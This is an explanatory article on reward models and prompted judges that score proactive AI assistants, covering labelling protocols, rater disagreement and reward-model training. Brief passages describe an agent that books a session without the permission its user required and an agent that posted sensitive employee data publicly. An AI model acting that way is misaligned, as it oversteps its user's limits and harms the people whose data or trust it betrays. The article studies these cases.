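# Reward models that judge how proactive a language model is, and how well they agree with people

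## What proactiveness is and what a judge of it must decide

A proactive assistant is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that offers help before anyone asks for it. An ordinary assistant waits for a request, such as one to summarize a report, and people can judge its work against that request. Without a request, whether the help was worth offering depends on what the user wanted at that moment, which they may not have told anyone. Researchers who measure or train proactive assistants therefore need a judge, which can be either people who evaluate the offers or a model that predicts how people would evaluate them.

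In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compare how two models respond to a programmer who is building payments into an application. She opens the documentation of a payment service, then searches for "OAuth authentication tutorial". (OAuth is a standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf.) OpenAI's GPT-4o stayed silent, on the ground that the user was making methodical progress. A small model that the researchers had trained for proactive work offered to summarise the search results and recommend tutorials. Lu and colleagues count GPT-4o's silence as the failure. In a second example, a user does nothing for a while, double-clicks the icon of a code editor, and does nothing more. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of GPT-4o, offered a quick-start guide to the editor, while the trained model stayed silent. Here Lu and colleagues judge silence to be the better response.

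GPT-4o's reasoning about the programmer is reasonable. Many people working through documentation would rather be left alone, and the log of her clicks doesn't show whether she is one of them. A judge has to decide whether staying silent was right, as well as whether offering help was. In *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models in simulated everyday situations, and they could accept a response in which the model only watched. They never faulted Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, for failing to act, but they accepted only 55% of its responses. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash held back in 30% of its responses, and annotators faulted it for inaction in 7% of cases, yet it had the highest acceptance rate, 73%. A judge that looked only for missed help would wrongly rank Qwen above Gemini.

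### Three abilities under one name

Lu and colleagues call an agent proactive if it watches what a user does (keystrokes, mouse clicks, clipboard contents, web pages) and either proposes a task the user might want done or proposes nothing. The agent can do this without a conversation under way.

*ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the company Boson AI, defines proactiveness in a conversation as acting on a need the user implied but never stated. In one example, a user has finished preparing for an event installation and signs off, mentioning in passing that she will load her hatchback after work tomorrow. One model wishes her a safe drive. Another advises her to pack in reverse order of installation, so that the projector stand and extension cord come out first. Only the second reply counts as proactive. The definition excludes polished compliance with a request,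 questions about things the user has already explained, and closing lines such as "let me know if you need anything".

De Min, Roy and colleagues (2026) use the word "proactive" in a third sense in *ProactiveBench*, a test for models that take images as well as text. For example, someone shows the model a picture and asks what is behind the blue blocks. The model cannot see behind them, so it can guess, decline to answer, or ask the user to move them. De Min and colleagues call asking proactive. Lu and colleagues' data set is also called ProactiveBench, but it has different authors, data and subject, so De Min and colleagues' test is best called the multimodal ProactiveBench.

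These differences affect what the judge can compare the model's output with. In the multimodal benchmark, the model is asked a question, and the judge can compare the reply with a list of correct answers and sensible requests. In ProactBench, the judge has a marking scheme for each scored turn, which a language model writes before the tested model replies. The judge of Lu and colleagues' agent has the log of events and the agent's proposal, but nothing to compare them with.

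They also differ on whether an agent must be able to stay silent. *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), counts an intervention as proactive only if the agent could have stayed silent and chose to speak based on its beliefs about the user. A timer that the user set last night doesn't count, because it goes off without making that choice. By this standard, ProactBench tests what a model offers but not its decision to offer something, because the model has to reply at every scored turn. Tang and colleagues point out that it has no "silence gate". From here on, proactiveness means offering or doing something useful that the user has not asked for, and staying silent when nothing is needed. This is close to the definition used by Lu and colleagues, whose work is the one that centers on a trained judge of proactiveness.

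### Proposal, need and acceptance

Lu and colleagues write the problem down with a few symbols. At each moment the agent receives the latest events E, the user's activities A and the state S of the computer (open pages, files and so on), and from these it produces a proposal P. The proposal may be empty, P = ∅, which is how silence enters the formulas. N records need: N = 1 if the user needs assistance at that moment and N = 0 if she does not. R is the verdict, and it takes the value 1 in two situations:

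- the agent proposed something and the user accepts it, or
- the agent proposed nothing and N = 0.

In every other situation, R = 0. The agent's goal is to maximize the expected value of R. Correct silence and correct speech earn the same reward, so the agent has no built-in reason to prefer talking.

Need and proposal combine into four cases, which Lu and colleagues use to check their judge.

| Case | Need | What the agent does | R | Original name |
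|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed need | N = 1 | stays silent | 0 | Missed-Needed |
| Correct silence | N = 0 | stays silent | 1 | Non-Response |
| Accepted proposal | N = 1 | offers help, and the user accepts | 1 | Correct-Detection |
| Unneeded proposal | N = 0 | offers help | 0 | False-Detection |

The table omits one case, the wrong proposal. Suppose the programmer does want help with OAuth, but the agent offers to tidy her bookmarks. She needs help (N = 1), the agent has spoken (P ≠ ∅), and she turns the offer down. R is correctly 0, but none of the four rows fits.

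This case is not unusual. In three of the four types of bad offer that Lu and colleagues describe, the problem is what the agent offered, which was not a task, was too vague to carry out, or was irrelevant. For example, when a user searched for how to make an element fade in and out in JavaScript, GPT-4o-mini proposed compiling a list of resources on advanced topics related to the search, which is vague and more than the user wanted. Only the fourth type, the unwanted interruption, is purely about whether to speak. Yet their formulas for scoring agents count every rejected offer as a false positive, whether it was wrong or unneeded. R = 0 therefore doesn't show whether an agent should speak less or make better proposals.

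Pei and colleagues have the best evidence on how mixed that category is. Their annotators rejected 3,575 of the 8,000 responses. Based on the published rates, only about 220 of these were silences. The rest were interventions, and for these the annotators recorded whether the help came too early or too late and whether it did too much or too little. Premature or excessive help accounted for 61% of all rejections. A premature offer is similar to an unneeded one, because the help is not needed yet. But the annotators also rejected help that came at the right time. In those cases, reminders tended to do too little, while actions the agent carried out by itself tended to do too much. These are wrong proposals, which a yes-or-no label on need would have missed.

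### Reward models and prompted judges

A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict the verdict or score a person would give. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where a second model can then learn to raise the predicted score. Many reward models output a single number. Lu and colleagues built theirs by training a small open model from Meta on their annotators' labels, and it instead writes a short line of reasoning in the first person, as if it were the user, followed by the word "accepted" or "rejected".

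In one of their examples, the user searches for remote-working software, opens results and scrolls through them for just under three minutes. The agent proposes nothing, and the reward model accepts this on the grounds that a new task could disrupt the user's workflow. In a similar case from a labelled record of human verdicts, a user browses a shop's eco-friendly loungewear and takes notes on its prices for brand research. The agent again proposes nothing, but all three annotators reject the silence. Perhaps the note-taking made the difference, or perhaps the annotators would have rejected the silence during the software search too. It takes a fair number of such cases, each with human labels, to find out whether a judge agrees with people about when an agent should propose something.

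A prompted judge is a general language model given instructions for the task but not trained on human labels for it. *PRISM (2026)*, a method for deciding when an agent should step in, has three large models vote on each moment under Lu and colleagues' criteria. Harfi and colleagues give GPT-5.4 the conversation and the marking scheme. De Min and colleagues use Qwen3-8B because free-form answers need interpreting. For example, the judge has to count a request for a "change in perspective" as a request to move the camera.

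Reward models and prompted judges can both receive instructions, but a reward model is also trained on people's labels. The prompt for Lu and colleagues' reward model includes rules for accepting or rejecting an empty proposal, and another for limiting interruptions by accepting only valuable tasks. A general model given the same prompt without the training would be a prompted judge. Training adds a standard that nobody has managed to write down, such as how much scrolling it takes before an offer becomes welcome, along with the habits of the people who did the labelling. Editing the prompt changes a prompted judge's standard, but where the prompt is vague, for example about who a task must be valuable to, the judge's decisions depend on the general model's own leanings.

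Asking people for every verdict is expensive and slow. Pei and colleagues collected 800 human verdicts per model, so adding an eleventh model under the same protocol would require 800 more. Speed matters even more when the verdict is part of a running process. Lu and colleagues generate training data in a simulation where the next events depend on whether the simulated user accepts the agent's proposal, and a person cannot make that decision for thousands of events. A fixed judge also applies the same standard to every model over time, though it repeats the same mistakes. The judge must also recognize more than one good answer. The programmer might have welcomed a summary of the search results, a good tutorial or a working code sample, and a program that compared the agent's words with one stored answer would mark two of the three wrong.

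### Acceptance, need and benefit

Need is whether the user, in her current situation, would want help. Acceptance is how she responds to a particular offer. Benefit is how much better off she ends up than if the agent had stayed silent. People who build judges collect labels for need and acceptance, but readers may mistake the resulting score for a measure of benefit.

Even need and acceptance are hard to separate in the labels. Lu and colleagues' annotators saw several proposals for each moment and could tick "reject all", which the researchers read as no need for help (N = 0). But the written guidelines also told annotators to tick it if none of the proposals was appropriate, so a user who wanted help that no model proposed could be recorded as needing none. *PRISM* asks for the two judgements separately and then multiplies them, so its label is positive only if the user needs help and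 is likely to accept it. If the user needs help but would turn it down, *PRISM*'s label is negative and favours silence, whereas Lu and colleagues' R counts the same silence as a missed need.

How sure an agent should be before it speaks also depends on how good its offer is. Let p be the probability that the user needs help, b the value of the help if she does, and c the harm of interrupting her if she does not. If silence is worth 0, speaking is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average, which is positive when p is greater than c / (b + c). If c is 1, an agent should offer an excellent tutorial worth 3 once p passes one quarter, but should make a vague offer worth 0.5 only once p passes two thirds. When p is one half, it should therefore offer the tutorial and withhold the vague offer, though the user's need is identical. Tang and colleagues prove a more general version for a ranked list of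 possible actions. In their full model, silence is worth more than zero because an agent that waits can learn something and still speak later. R leaves out this value, so waiting is an error whenever N = 1 now, even if the offer would be much better in a minute.

Users can also accept many of an agent's proposals even when the agent often fails. *Proactive Agent Research Environment (2026)* tests assistants on simulated users. A user played by GPT-5-mini accepted 80% of the proposals from an agent running on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the agent's success rate was 46%. The first figure is a share of proposals and the second appears to be a share of runs, so they are not directly comparable. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet played the user, it accepted 50% of the same agent's proposals, so an acceptance rate depends partly on the user.

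People accept and refuse help for reasons that have little to do with whether the work is correct. In a 30-participant study in *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), willingness to accept help was 27% when correct help competed with ongoing work, and 98% when the agent worked overnight and its output needed correcting in the morning. Some harm also appears only after the person has accepted or refused. In one scenario, a user tells an agent that books review sessions for a language class to always ask first. On the fourth day it books a session without asking, though the slot is free and nothing goes wrong. After missteps of this kind, participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale. When the agent then returned to good behaviour, they rated its last intervention as appropriate (4.71), but their trust, at 3.43, remained a point below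 where it had started. A judge that scores each moment separately would rate that last intervention highly and miss the lasting loss of trust.

Prompted judges in the same work similarly did not clearly separate trust from capability. Their trust ratings mostly tracked the agent's capability (a correlation of 0.70). Claude Opus 5 received 4.72 out of 5 for being understandable, one of the components of trust, although it went exactly as far as the user wanted in only 52% of cases.

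Tang and colleagues accurately classify Lu and colleagues' score as a "reward-model acceptance proxy". They add that acceptance is easy to inflate, by approaching people who tend to agree or by making yes the default, and that an agent that learns only from visible reactions gets no feedback when it leaves a user alone. To measure benefit, researchers would have to randomize whether the agent speaks at real moments, then track outcomes for the people in both groups. None of the 13 benchmarks and studies that Tang and colleagues compare does this over the long term.

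## Collecting the human judgements

A reward model can only learn the standard in its labels. Lu and colleagues describe their labelling protocol in enough detail to trace how each step shaped the labels. Several steps had effects they may not have intended.

### From activity log to label

Lu and colleagues started with a log of someone's computer use, recorded with a modified open-source activity tracker. One record covers about ten seconds and contains a left click, the typed characters "swift ui ctrl_l liebiao" and the Enter key. ("Liebiao" is Chinese for "list", and SwiftUI is Apple's toolkit for building app interfaces.) They merged such records into longer segments, which a language model rewrote as sentences like "The user opens a new browser tab and navigates to the Google homepage."

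Hardly anyone could judge an offer of help from key presses alone, so the rewriting is necessary, but it removes evidence. In one sample the user "typed insights related to digital payment systems". An annotator learns the topic of the paragraph from this, but not whether it was going badly, which someone looking at the screen could tell.

Nine language models then predict what task the user might want done. Lu and colleagues keep five of the nine predictions. They turn each one into a vector with an OpenAI embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar directions, and keep the five with the smallest total cosine distance. (The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is close to 0 for paraphrases.)

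This favours typical suggestions. Suppose six models offer to summarise the results for the programmer who searched for an OAuth tutorial, while three others offer a working code sample, a check of her payment code for security holes, and help tidying her bookmarks. The five suggestions kept will probably all be summaries. Annotators are spared the bookmark suggestion, but they also never see the code sample, which she might have liked best. The reward model is therefore trained on few labels for unusual proposals, good or bad, and has to extrapolate when an agent makes one. The labels are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number. If every event supplied five entries, the final 1,760 would cover only 352 events, often with several versions of one idea.

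Three annotators read the events and the five proposals. They tick every proposal that fits their potential needs without disrupting their work too much, or they tick "reject all". They repeat this as new events appear, so they judge each moment without knowing what the user did next, as the agent must. Annotators reject a single proposal by leaving its box empty, so an empty box can mean either that they disliked the proposal or that they skimmed past it.

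Lu and colleagues set N = 1 if an annotator accepts a proposal and N = 0 if the annotator ticks "reject all". The guidelines tell annotators to tick "reject all" both when no proposal fits and when they don't want to be disturbed. An agent should look for a better proposal in the first case and wait in the second, but the label is N = 0 in both. The label also depends on the nine models that wrote the proposals. If the models had been better, annotators would have accepted more proposals, and more events would have counted as moments of need even though the user's situation was the same.

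Lu and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a second kind of item, which has only two choices and asks whether help is needed at all. Annotators may not tick "reject all" on these items. The main format also has an advantage. When annotators accept two of the five proposals, the other three are wrong proposals, so the protocol can collect the case that their four categories leave out.

Annotators decide each proposal by majority vote, and the result can contradict what most of them think about need. Suppose one annotator accepts only the summary, another accepts only the code sample, and the third ticks "reject all". Each proposal loses by two votes to one, so N = 0, although two of the three annotators thought the programmer would want help. Lu and colleagues' description could also mean that they set N before the vote, in which case one annotator accepting one proposal is enough for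 N = 1.

The dataset has 1,760 entries, each with the events, a proposal (possibly empty) and three decisions. Lu and colleagues report over 91.67% agreement among annotators on the test portion. They also had GPT-4o write a fuller explanation of each human judgement, which may not match the annotators' actual reasons.

### Outside annotators and real users

Lu and colleagues' annotators were computer science students who received rewards for the work. They probably understand a programmer's log well, but they have to imagine being the user. They could be too welcoming, because reading proposals is their task and doesn't interrupt other work, or too dismissive, because they don't feel the frustration of being stuck. It is hard to say which effect is larger without verdicts from the users themselves on the same moments.

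Users can also ignore an offer, which the annotators could not do. In the live version of Lu and colleagues' agent, a proposal appears as a notification that the user can accept, dismiss or leave alone. If the user dismisses it, the agent tries to propose something in another way. If she leaves it alone, the agent assumes she is busy and makes fewer proposals. The agent therefore tries to distinguish a wrong proposal from a badly timed one, whereas an annotator's empty box could mean either. However, the agent will misread a user who didn't see the notification.

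Professional developers' reactions to offers of help depend on when the offers come during their work. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 developers for five days as they used a JetBrains code editor. An assistant in the editor offered to improve their code after an ambiguous prompt, after they declined an edit by the AI, and after a commit, when a developer saves finished work to the project's history. It intervened 229 times. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers made after a commit but dismissed 62% of those made after a declined edit.

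The designers had treated a declined edit as a sign that the developer might want more help, but the developers mostly disagreed. Timing may not explain the whole difference, because the offers also differed in content, and the ones after a commit appeared as a pop-up instead of a cue inside the editor. "Engaged" is also weaker than "accepted", because a developer could open a suggestion and still refuse the code change inside it. A researcher who builds labels from such a log has to choose which of the two clicks counts.

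Even a real acceptance is imperfect evidence of need. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with AI suggestions, participants readily kept text they only loosely agreed with because keeping it took the least effort. Many treated it as a template they could edit later, which seemed to make them more willing to accept it. Participants also praised how well the AI's sentences were built, whatever opinion they expressed (in one participant's words, "the sentences were perfectly constructed!"). An outside annotator has less reason to accept text to save effort, since she doesn't have to write it.

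Rejections can be just as hard to interpret. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), which analyses a company's logs of accepted and rejected code, cites earlier work in which developers expected generated code to match their personal style. A developer who expects this may reject correct code that she needs, and an annotator who has never seen her other code couldn't predict the rejection.

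### Labels inferred from behaviour

Researchers can also infer labels from what people do anyway, instead of asking them for judgements. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers' computers for a month, taking a screenshot every second. The volunteers were mostly students in late undergraduate or master's programmes. The data set has 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of work, and in 7,222 of them, about a quarter, the user was using a language model. Those events are the positive cases, on the reasoning that someone who turned to a chatbot needed help and a proactive agent should have offered it.

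This data records needs that arose in real work, so they aren't biased by an annotator's imagination or a set of proposals. But it counts a user who struggled on alone or asked a colleague as needing nothing, and a user who wanted to ask a question might not have welcomed an interruption a minute earlier. It also has no labels for wrong proposals, because nobody in the data accepts or refuses an offer.

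A vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) labelled the events, so people didn't make these judgements either. The model looked at up to six screenshots per event and decided whether the user was using a chatbot. The researchers report a 97.6% success rate, which they say they verified by inspecting 100 random events, but no whole number of events out of 100 gives that percentage. A wrong label here would probably come from misreading the screen, which is easier to check than a mistake about what the user needed.

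*ProAgentBench* also provides evidence on whether real records are worth collecting. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, the open Meta model that Lu and colleagues used for their judge, to predict when a user needs help. Without this training, the model was right 57.3% of the time. Training on synthetic examples raised this to 62.1%, and training on 741 real ones raised it to 74.0%. The real examples had an advantage because the test cases came from the same collection, so the gap might be smaller for other users.

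Real requests also come in clusters. The researchers measure this with a burstiness score, B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between interactions. Perfectly regular interactions give −1, independent random ones give about 0, and values near 1 mean tight clusters with long pauses between them. The volunteers scored 0.787, while a language model deciding whether to interact at the same candidate moments scored 0.166. A simulated user therefore spaces requests too evenly, and a judge trained on those requests would underestimate how much one request predicts the next.

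In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) infer labels from users' follow-up messages in WildChat, a large collection of conversations between people and language models. The labels rate the general quality of replies, not proactiveness. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no opinion of the previous reply, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Satisfied users mostly move on to the next request. A language model sorted the feedback into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and the researchers dropped the neutral level. This left about 186,000 labelled replies, roughly a hundred times as many as Lu and colleagues have.

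A few systematic labelling errors can greatly change a reward model's judgements. Users often complain when a model refuses a request, even if it was right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found and fixed 572 such complaints, about 0.3% of the data. Without the fix, their smaller reward model's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on cases where refusing was correct and rose from 72.0% to 97.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer, so the uncorrected labels had made it favour answering in general. A judge of proactivity could be just as sensitive to errors in labels about when to stay silent. If annotators routinely tick "reject all" when they wanted different help, even a small share of such labels could make the judge noticeably more tolerant of silence.

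Peng and colleagues also found that, with data sets of equal size, feedback from ten times as many users consistently produced a better reward model. This is a reason to worry about relying on computer science students alone. But labels taken from users' replies can't easily replace annotators for proactive agents, because an agent that stays silent gives the user nothing to reply to.

### When raters disagree

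*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three sources of disagreement between annotators: attention errors, genuine differences in how people interpret the task, and the effect of forcing a choice. For example, if two annotators accept the offer to summarise the OAuth results and a third rejects it, the third may have misread the log, may dislike interruptions more than the others do, or may have found both answers reasonable and had to pick one.

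They write the observed ratings of an item as O = F(Eθ\*). Here θ\* is the distribution of people's considered views, including the view that several answers are reasonable. E adds errors, and F describes how people who see several reasonable answers choose one. F alone can reverse a majority, even when nobody's views change. Suppose 20% of people would only accept the offer of a summary, 20% would only reject it, 60% find either answer reasonable, and nobody makes mistakes. The offer gets 68% approval if four in five of that 60% tick "accept", and 32% if one in five does.

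The same effect distorts comparisons between judges and people. A judge may hold the same views as the raters but choose differently when two answers are reasonable, which unfairly lowers its agreement score. Guerdan and colleagues show that the judge that scores best on forced choices can be among the worst once they account for this. Their experiment concerned toxic comments, but the question of whether to interrupt someone seems at least as likely to have two reasonable answers. They recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option achieves this, provided raters know to use it whenever both answers are reasonable.

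Raters can disagree because their preferences differ, even when nobody errs and nobody is undecided. Suppose two raters apply the earlier threshold for speaking, c / (b + c), and agree that the probability of need is one half and that the help is worth b = 1. The first minds interruptions less (c = 0.5), so her threshold is one third and she accepts. The second minds them more (c = 2), so his threshold is two thirds and he rejects. Each judgement is correct for the rater who made it. The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study did differ in the timing they preferred, how much control they wanted and how detailed they thought suggestions should be. One developer who tried an early version wanted to separate writing code from optimising it, and to get the review only once he felt ready.

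Researchers can partly tell whether disagreements between raters come from noise or taste by showing each rater some items twice. A rater who contradicts herself was probably inattentive or found the choice close. If she repeats her answers and keeps rejecting offers that others accept, the disagreement is more likely a matter of taste. This only works if the data record who gave each vote. Lu and colleagues' sample entry includes the three votes, so others can see how close each decision was, but it does not identify the raters.

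Taking the majority vote of three raters discards a lot of this information. If a share q of possible raters would accept an offer, a majority of three random raters will accept it with probability 3q² − 2q³. For an offer that 60% would accept, that probability is 65%, so the label is "rejected" about a third of the time. Unanimity is also weak evidence, because three raters will all agree a quarter of the time even when people are evenly split.

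These errors may largely cancel out over many items when agents are ranked by how well they serve an average user. But a majority label hides individual preferences, which matter most for an assistant that serves one person. Keeping the individual votes would not be enough to fix this in Lu and colleagues' reward model. Its input contains the events and the proposal but not how the user feels about interruptions, so two users with identical logs get the same verdict on the same proposal.

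### What to decide before labelling

A team that collects its own labels should first write down what each label refers to. Raters who see one proposal at a time are in nearly the same position as a user who gets one notification. Raters who see five side by side work faster, but they also compare them, so a mediocre proposal looks better next to four bad ones. If a team keeps several proposals per event, it could select at least one that differs from the rest.

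The instructions should also specify how many minutes of activity raters see, whether they see screenshots or summaries, and what they know about the user. In *ProAgentBench*, models predicted what kind of help a user wanted more accurately when they saw more history, but gained little beyond five minutes, so five minutes is a sensible starting point for human raters too. Raters should not see what the user did afterwards unless the team wants judgements made with hindsight. If raters see something the judge will not, such as the user's calendar, the judge has to predict their decisions without the facts behind them.

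To judge whether the model should stay silent, raters need a separate question about whether the user would want help now, ideally before they see any proposals. A rater who then rejects every proposal can say whether the user needs nothing, needs something else or is too busy. If real users supply the labels, ignored offers should be recorded separately from dismissed ones.

Three raters per item are enough for a first pass over clear cases. But with three votes, the estimated share of people who would welcome an offer can only be 0, one third, two thirds or 1, so a team that cares about differences in taste should collect more votes on fewer items. When people are split 60–40 on an offer, going from three raters to fifteen raises the chance of identifying the majority view from 65% to 79%. The extra raters should come from the people who will use the assistant.

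Ties can occur even with three raters, because one may accept, one reject and one answer "maybe". Counting a tie as a rejection builds in a preference for fewer interruptions, which may be what the team wants. Dropping ties removes the hardest cases and makes any judge look better on the rest. Another rater can break the tie, but if people are evenly divided on the item, the result mostly depends on who that rater is. Where the training method allows it, the team can keep the split as the label.

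## Training a reward model on the judgements

The kind of reward model a team trains determines whether a split vote can serve as a label. A scalar reward model reads the log and a proposal and outputs a number. A generative reward model is a language model that writes a reason and then a verdict. Both usually start from an existing language model that can already interpret a sentence like "the user searched for an OAuth tutorial", so they only have to learn from the labels which offers people accept in that situation.

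### A single number, learned from pairs

A language model ends in a layer that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To make a scalar reward model, engineers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, r. Training uses people's choices between two proposals for the same moment, rather than target values for r, and adjusts the model until the preferred proposal tends to get the higher number.

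The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each option has a strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If p = eʳ, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

When a person has chosen A, the loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = −ln σ(r_A − r_B).

Suppose the model gives 1.2 to summarising the programmer's search results and 0.2 to tidying her bookmarks. The difference is 1, so the model's probability that she prefers the summary is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if she does and 1.31 if she prefers the tidying. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the option she rejected (0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second), so the model changes most when that probability was high.

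This loss also works when raters disagree. If 60% of raters prefer the summary, the average loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.6, which means a score difference d of about 0.41. Pairs that raters disagree on therefore end up with closer scores than pairs they agree on.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is a drawback for a proactive agent. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the loss unchanged, and the amount added could differ from one moment to the next. A score of 1.2 therefore shows that the summary is better than the bookmark help, but not that it is worth offering. One remedy is to include silence among the options. If silence scores 0.7 at this moment, the agent should offer the summary but not the bookmark help.

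A team could build such pairs from labels like Lu and colleagues'. If annotators accept two of five proposals, each accepted proposal ranks above silence and above the three rejected ones, and the comparisons between accepted and rejected proposals give six pairs. If annotators tick "reject all", silence ranks above all five. When the user needs help, a rejected proposal and silence both have R = 0, so the labels don't show which is worse.

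Another remedy is to train the reward model directly on yes-or-no labels. If r is its score, the loss is −ln σ(r) for an accepted proposal and −ln σ(−r) for a rejected one. A score of zero then means even odds of acceptance, and a team that wants fewer interruptions can require a higher score without retraining the model.

### A small pairwise model for another judgement

Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, trained a scalar model to judge how an agent should clean up after harm it has caused. In one test scenario, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It could delete the message, check who still has access, tell the people affected, or do several of these. Because the agent has to act, the scores only need to rank the plans and don't need a zero point.

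Annotators read a scenario and two plans, rated both plans on eight qualities such as speed and side harms, chose one and briefly explained why. The reward model learned only from the choice. Each training example contained the scenario, the state of the computer, the chosen plan and the rejected one.

Li and colleagues started from Qwen3-0.6B, an open Alibaba model with 0.6 billion parameters, and used 1,130 examples, nine tenths of them for training. They trained for up to three epochs (passes through the data) in batches of eight, with a learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Training took 20 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

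Li and colleagues tested the reward model inside an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote ten recovery plans, the reward model picked the one with the highest score, and the agent carried it out. Based on people's comparisons of complete runs, they estimate that this agent beats the same agent without plan selection 67% of the time. This win rate measures the whole agent, not the reward model's accuracy, which would be the share of held-out pairs on which the model picks the plan the annotator chose.

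Even a very good reward model would have modest accuracy on these pairs. Two annotators who rated the same pair agreed only slightly more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). If they chose the first and second plan equally often, they agreed on about 57% of pairs. A reward model that always picked the plan most people preferred would then match a single annotator on at most about 69% of pairs.

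It is also unclear how much the training contributed. When GPT-4.1 picked the plan using a written rubric instead, the agent beat the unaided one an estimated 61% of the time, and the difference between this and the trained selector's result was within the margin of error. Roughly a thousand comparisons were enough to train a useful selector, but it may be no better than a much larger model with good instructions.

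### A written reason and a verdict

Lu and colleagues built a generative reward model, which is trained like any other language model. It takes the instructions, the log and the proposal as input and learns to predict a target text one token at a time, with loss −Σ ln P(token | everything before it). The same model can judge either an offer or a silence, because it judges each one on its own rather than by comparison. Lu and colleagues trained it on the annotators' majority vote. Using each annotator's vote as a separate training example would let the model express a split vote, because it would learn a probability for "accepted".

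The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. They trained it on 1,640 labelled entries and held out 120, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Training took about an hour and a half on eight Nvidia A100 processors.

Two versions of the paper by Lu and colleagues differ on the remaining training settings. The preprint gives three epochs and a warm-up ratio (the share of training during which the learning rate rises to its full value) of 0.01, while the ICLR conference version gives five epochs and a ratio of 0.1. At about 51 updates per epoch, the preprint's settings come to roughly 154 updates, including one or two of warm-up, and the conference version's to roughly 256, including about 26 of warm-up.

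Both versions report identical test results for the judge, so they probably describe the same model. The preprint's values match those that both versions give for the proactive agent, which Lu and colleagues trained separately. They may have copied the agent's settings into the preprint by mistake and corrected them later. Five epochs and 0.1 are the better starting point for repeating the work, though it would be worth checking whether three epochs give a different judge.

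Besides the rules on silence and on accepting only valuable tasks, the instructions require the model to first work out the user's situation and needs from the log. The model must also write its thoughts before its verdict, so that the verdict can depend on them.

The instructions are the same for every training entry, so the labels determine how valuable a task has to be. Later editing the instructions to permit more interruptions may barely change the model's verdicts, because the instructions never varied during training.

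The reward model also judges one proposal at a time, so its verdicts on the same moment may contradict each other. It can reasonably reject both silence and an offer if the user needs help but not that help. It shouldn't accept both, because accepting silence means the user needs no help, while Lu and colleagues' labelling rule treats an accepted offer as evidence of need. Researchers could test for this by giving the model silence and several offers for each moment, then counting how often it accepts silence and at least one offer. Anyone can run this test, because Lu and colleagues released the trained model in March 2025. It is listed as LLaMA-3.1-8B-Active-RM in YancyLee's *ProactiveAgent* repository on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

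### An example verdict, line by line

The judge accepted the model's silence while a user searched for remote-working software. Its evidence was a log of the user's activity. A new tab opens six seconds after the search, and the user opens a page of search results after 32 seconds. At 48 seconds the user switches to another tab and scrolls. The next entry comes 105 seconds later, when the user goes back to browsing Bing. In the last entry, the user scrolls and clicks on specific results.

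The judge's 97-word explanation cites the risk of disrupting the user's workflow. It also includes the observations that the user is exploring the search results, has been switching between applications, has not been interrupted and has not indicated a need for help.

Some of this reasoning is weak. The log shows the user switching between browser tabs but not between applications. The lack of an interruption only restates that the agent stayed silent, so it is no evidence about whether the user needed help. The lack of a request isn't evidence either, because proactive agents exist to help people who haven't asked. A new task could disrupt almost any work, so the risk of disruption would justify silence in nearly every case. Only the description of the search is specific to this moment, and it could support the opposite verdict. A user who is back at the search results after two minutes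 may not have found what she wanted, and might welcome a comparison of three products.

The verdict may still be right. Lu and colleagues don't give the annotators' decision on this entry, so the entry shows the format of the judge's answers but not their accuracy. Comparing the judge's verdicts with human ones over many entries is a better test of its reliability than whether its explanations sound sensible.

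### What reasons written afterwards can teach

Lu and colleagues don't say exactly how they used GPT-4o's explanations of the human verdicts to train the reward model. The sample entry they publish from the labelled data contains no explanation. But the reward model's answers must include a thought, so the explanations may well have been part of the target text. Or they may have trained the model on verdicts alone and relied on Llama's existing ability to write reasons.

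If the explanations were in the target text, they could have helped the reward model learn which evidence matters. Suppose annotators usually reject offers made just after a user has opened a program and done nothing in it. GPT-4o's explanations for those entries would probably mention the inactivity, and the reward model would learn to check for it before giving a verdict. With only 1,640 entries, such a pattern might be easier to learn from explanations that state it than from the verdicts alone.

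But GPT-4o could have explained the opposite verdict on the software search just as fluently. Its explanations may also not reflect what these annotators cared about, since its own verdicts on the test entries matched theirs only about half the time. Where annotators relied on something outside the log, such as their own experience of a program, GPT-4o has to invent a reason from what the log contains.

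People's own reasons can contain information that a model would be unlikely to produce. In an early study by Li and colleagues, one participant disliked a plan to restart a data pipeline because they knew from working in the tech industry that a restart could disconnect people. A model explaining the same judgement afterwards might have written that the plan was slow.

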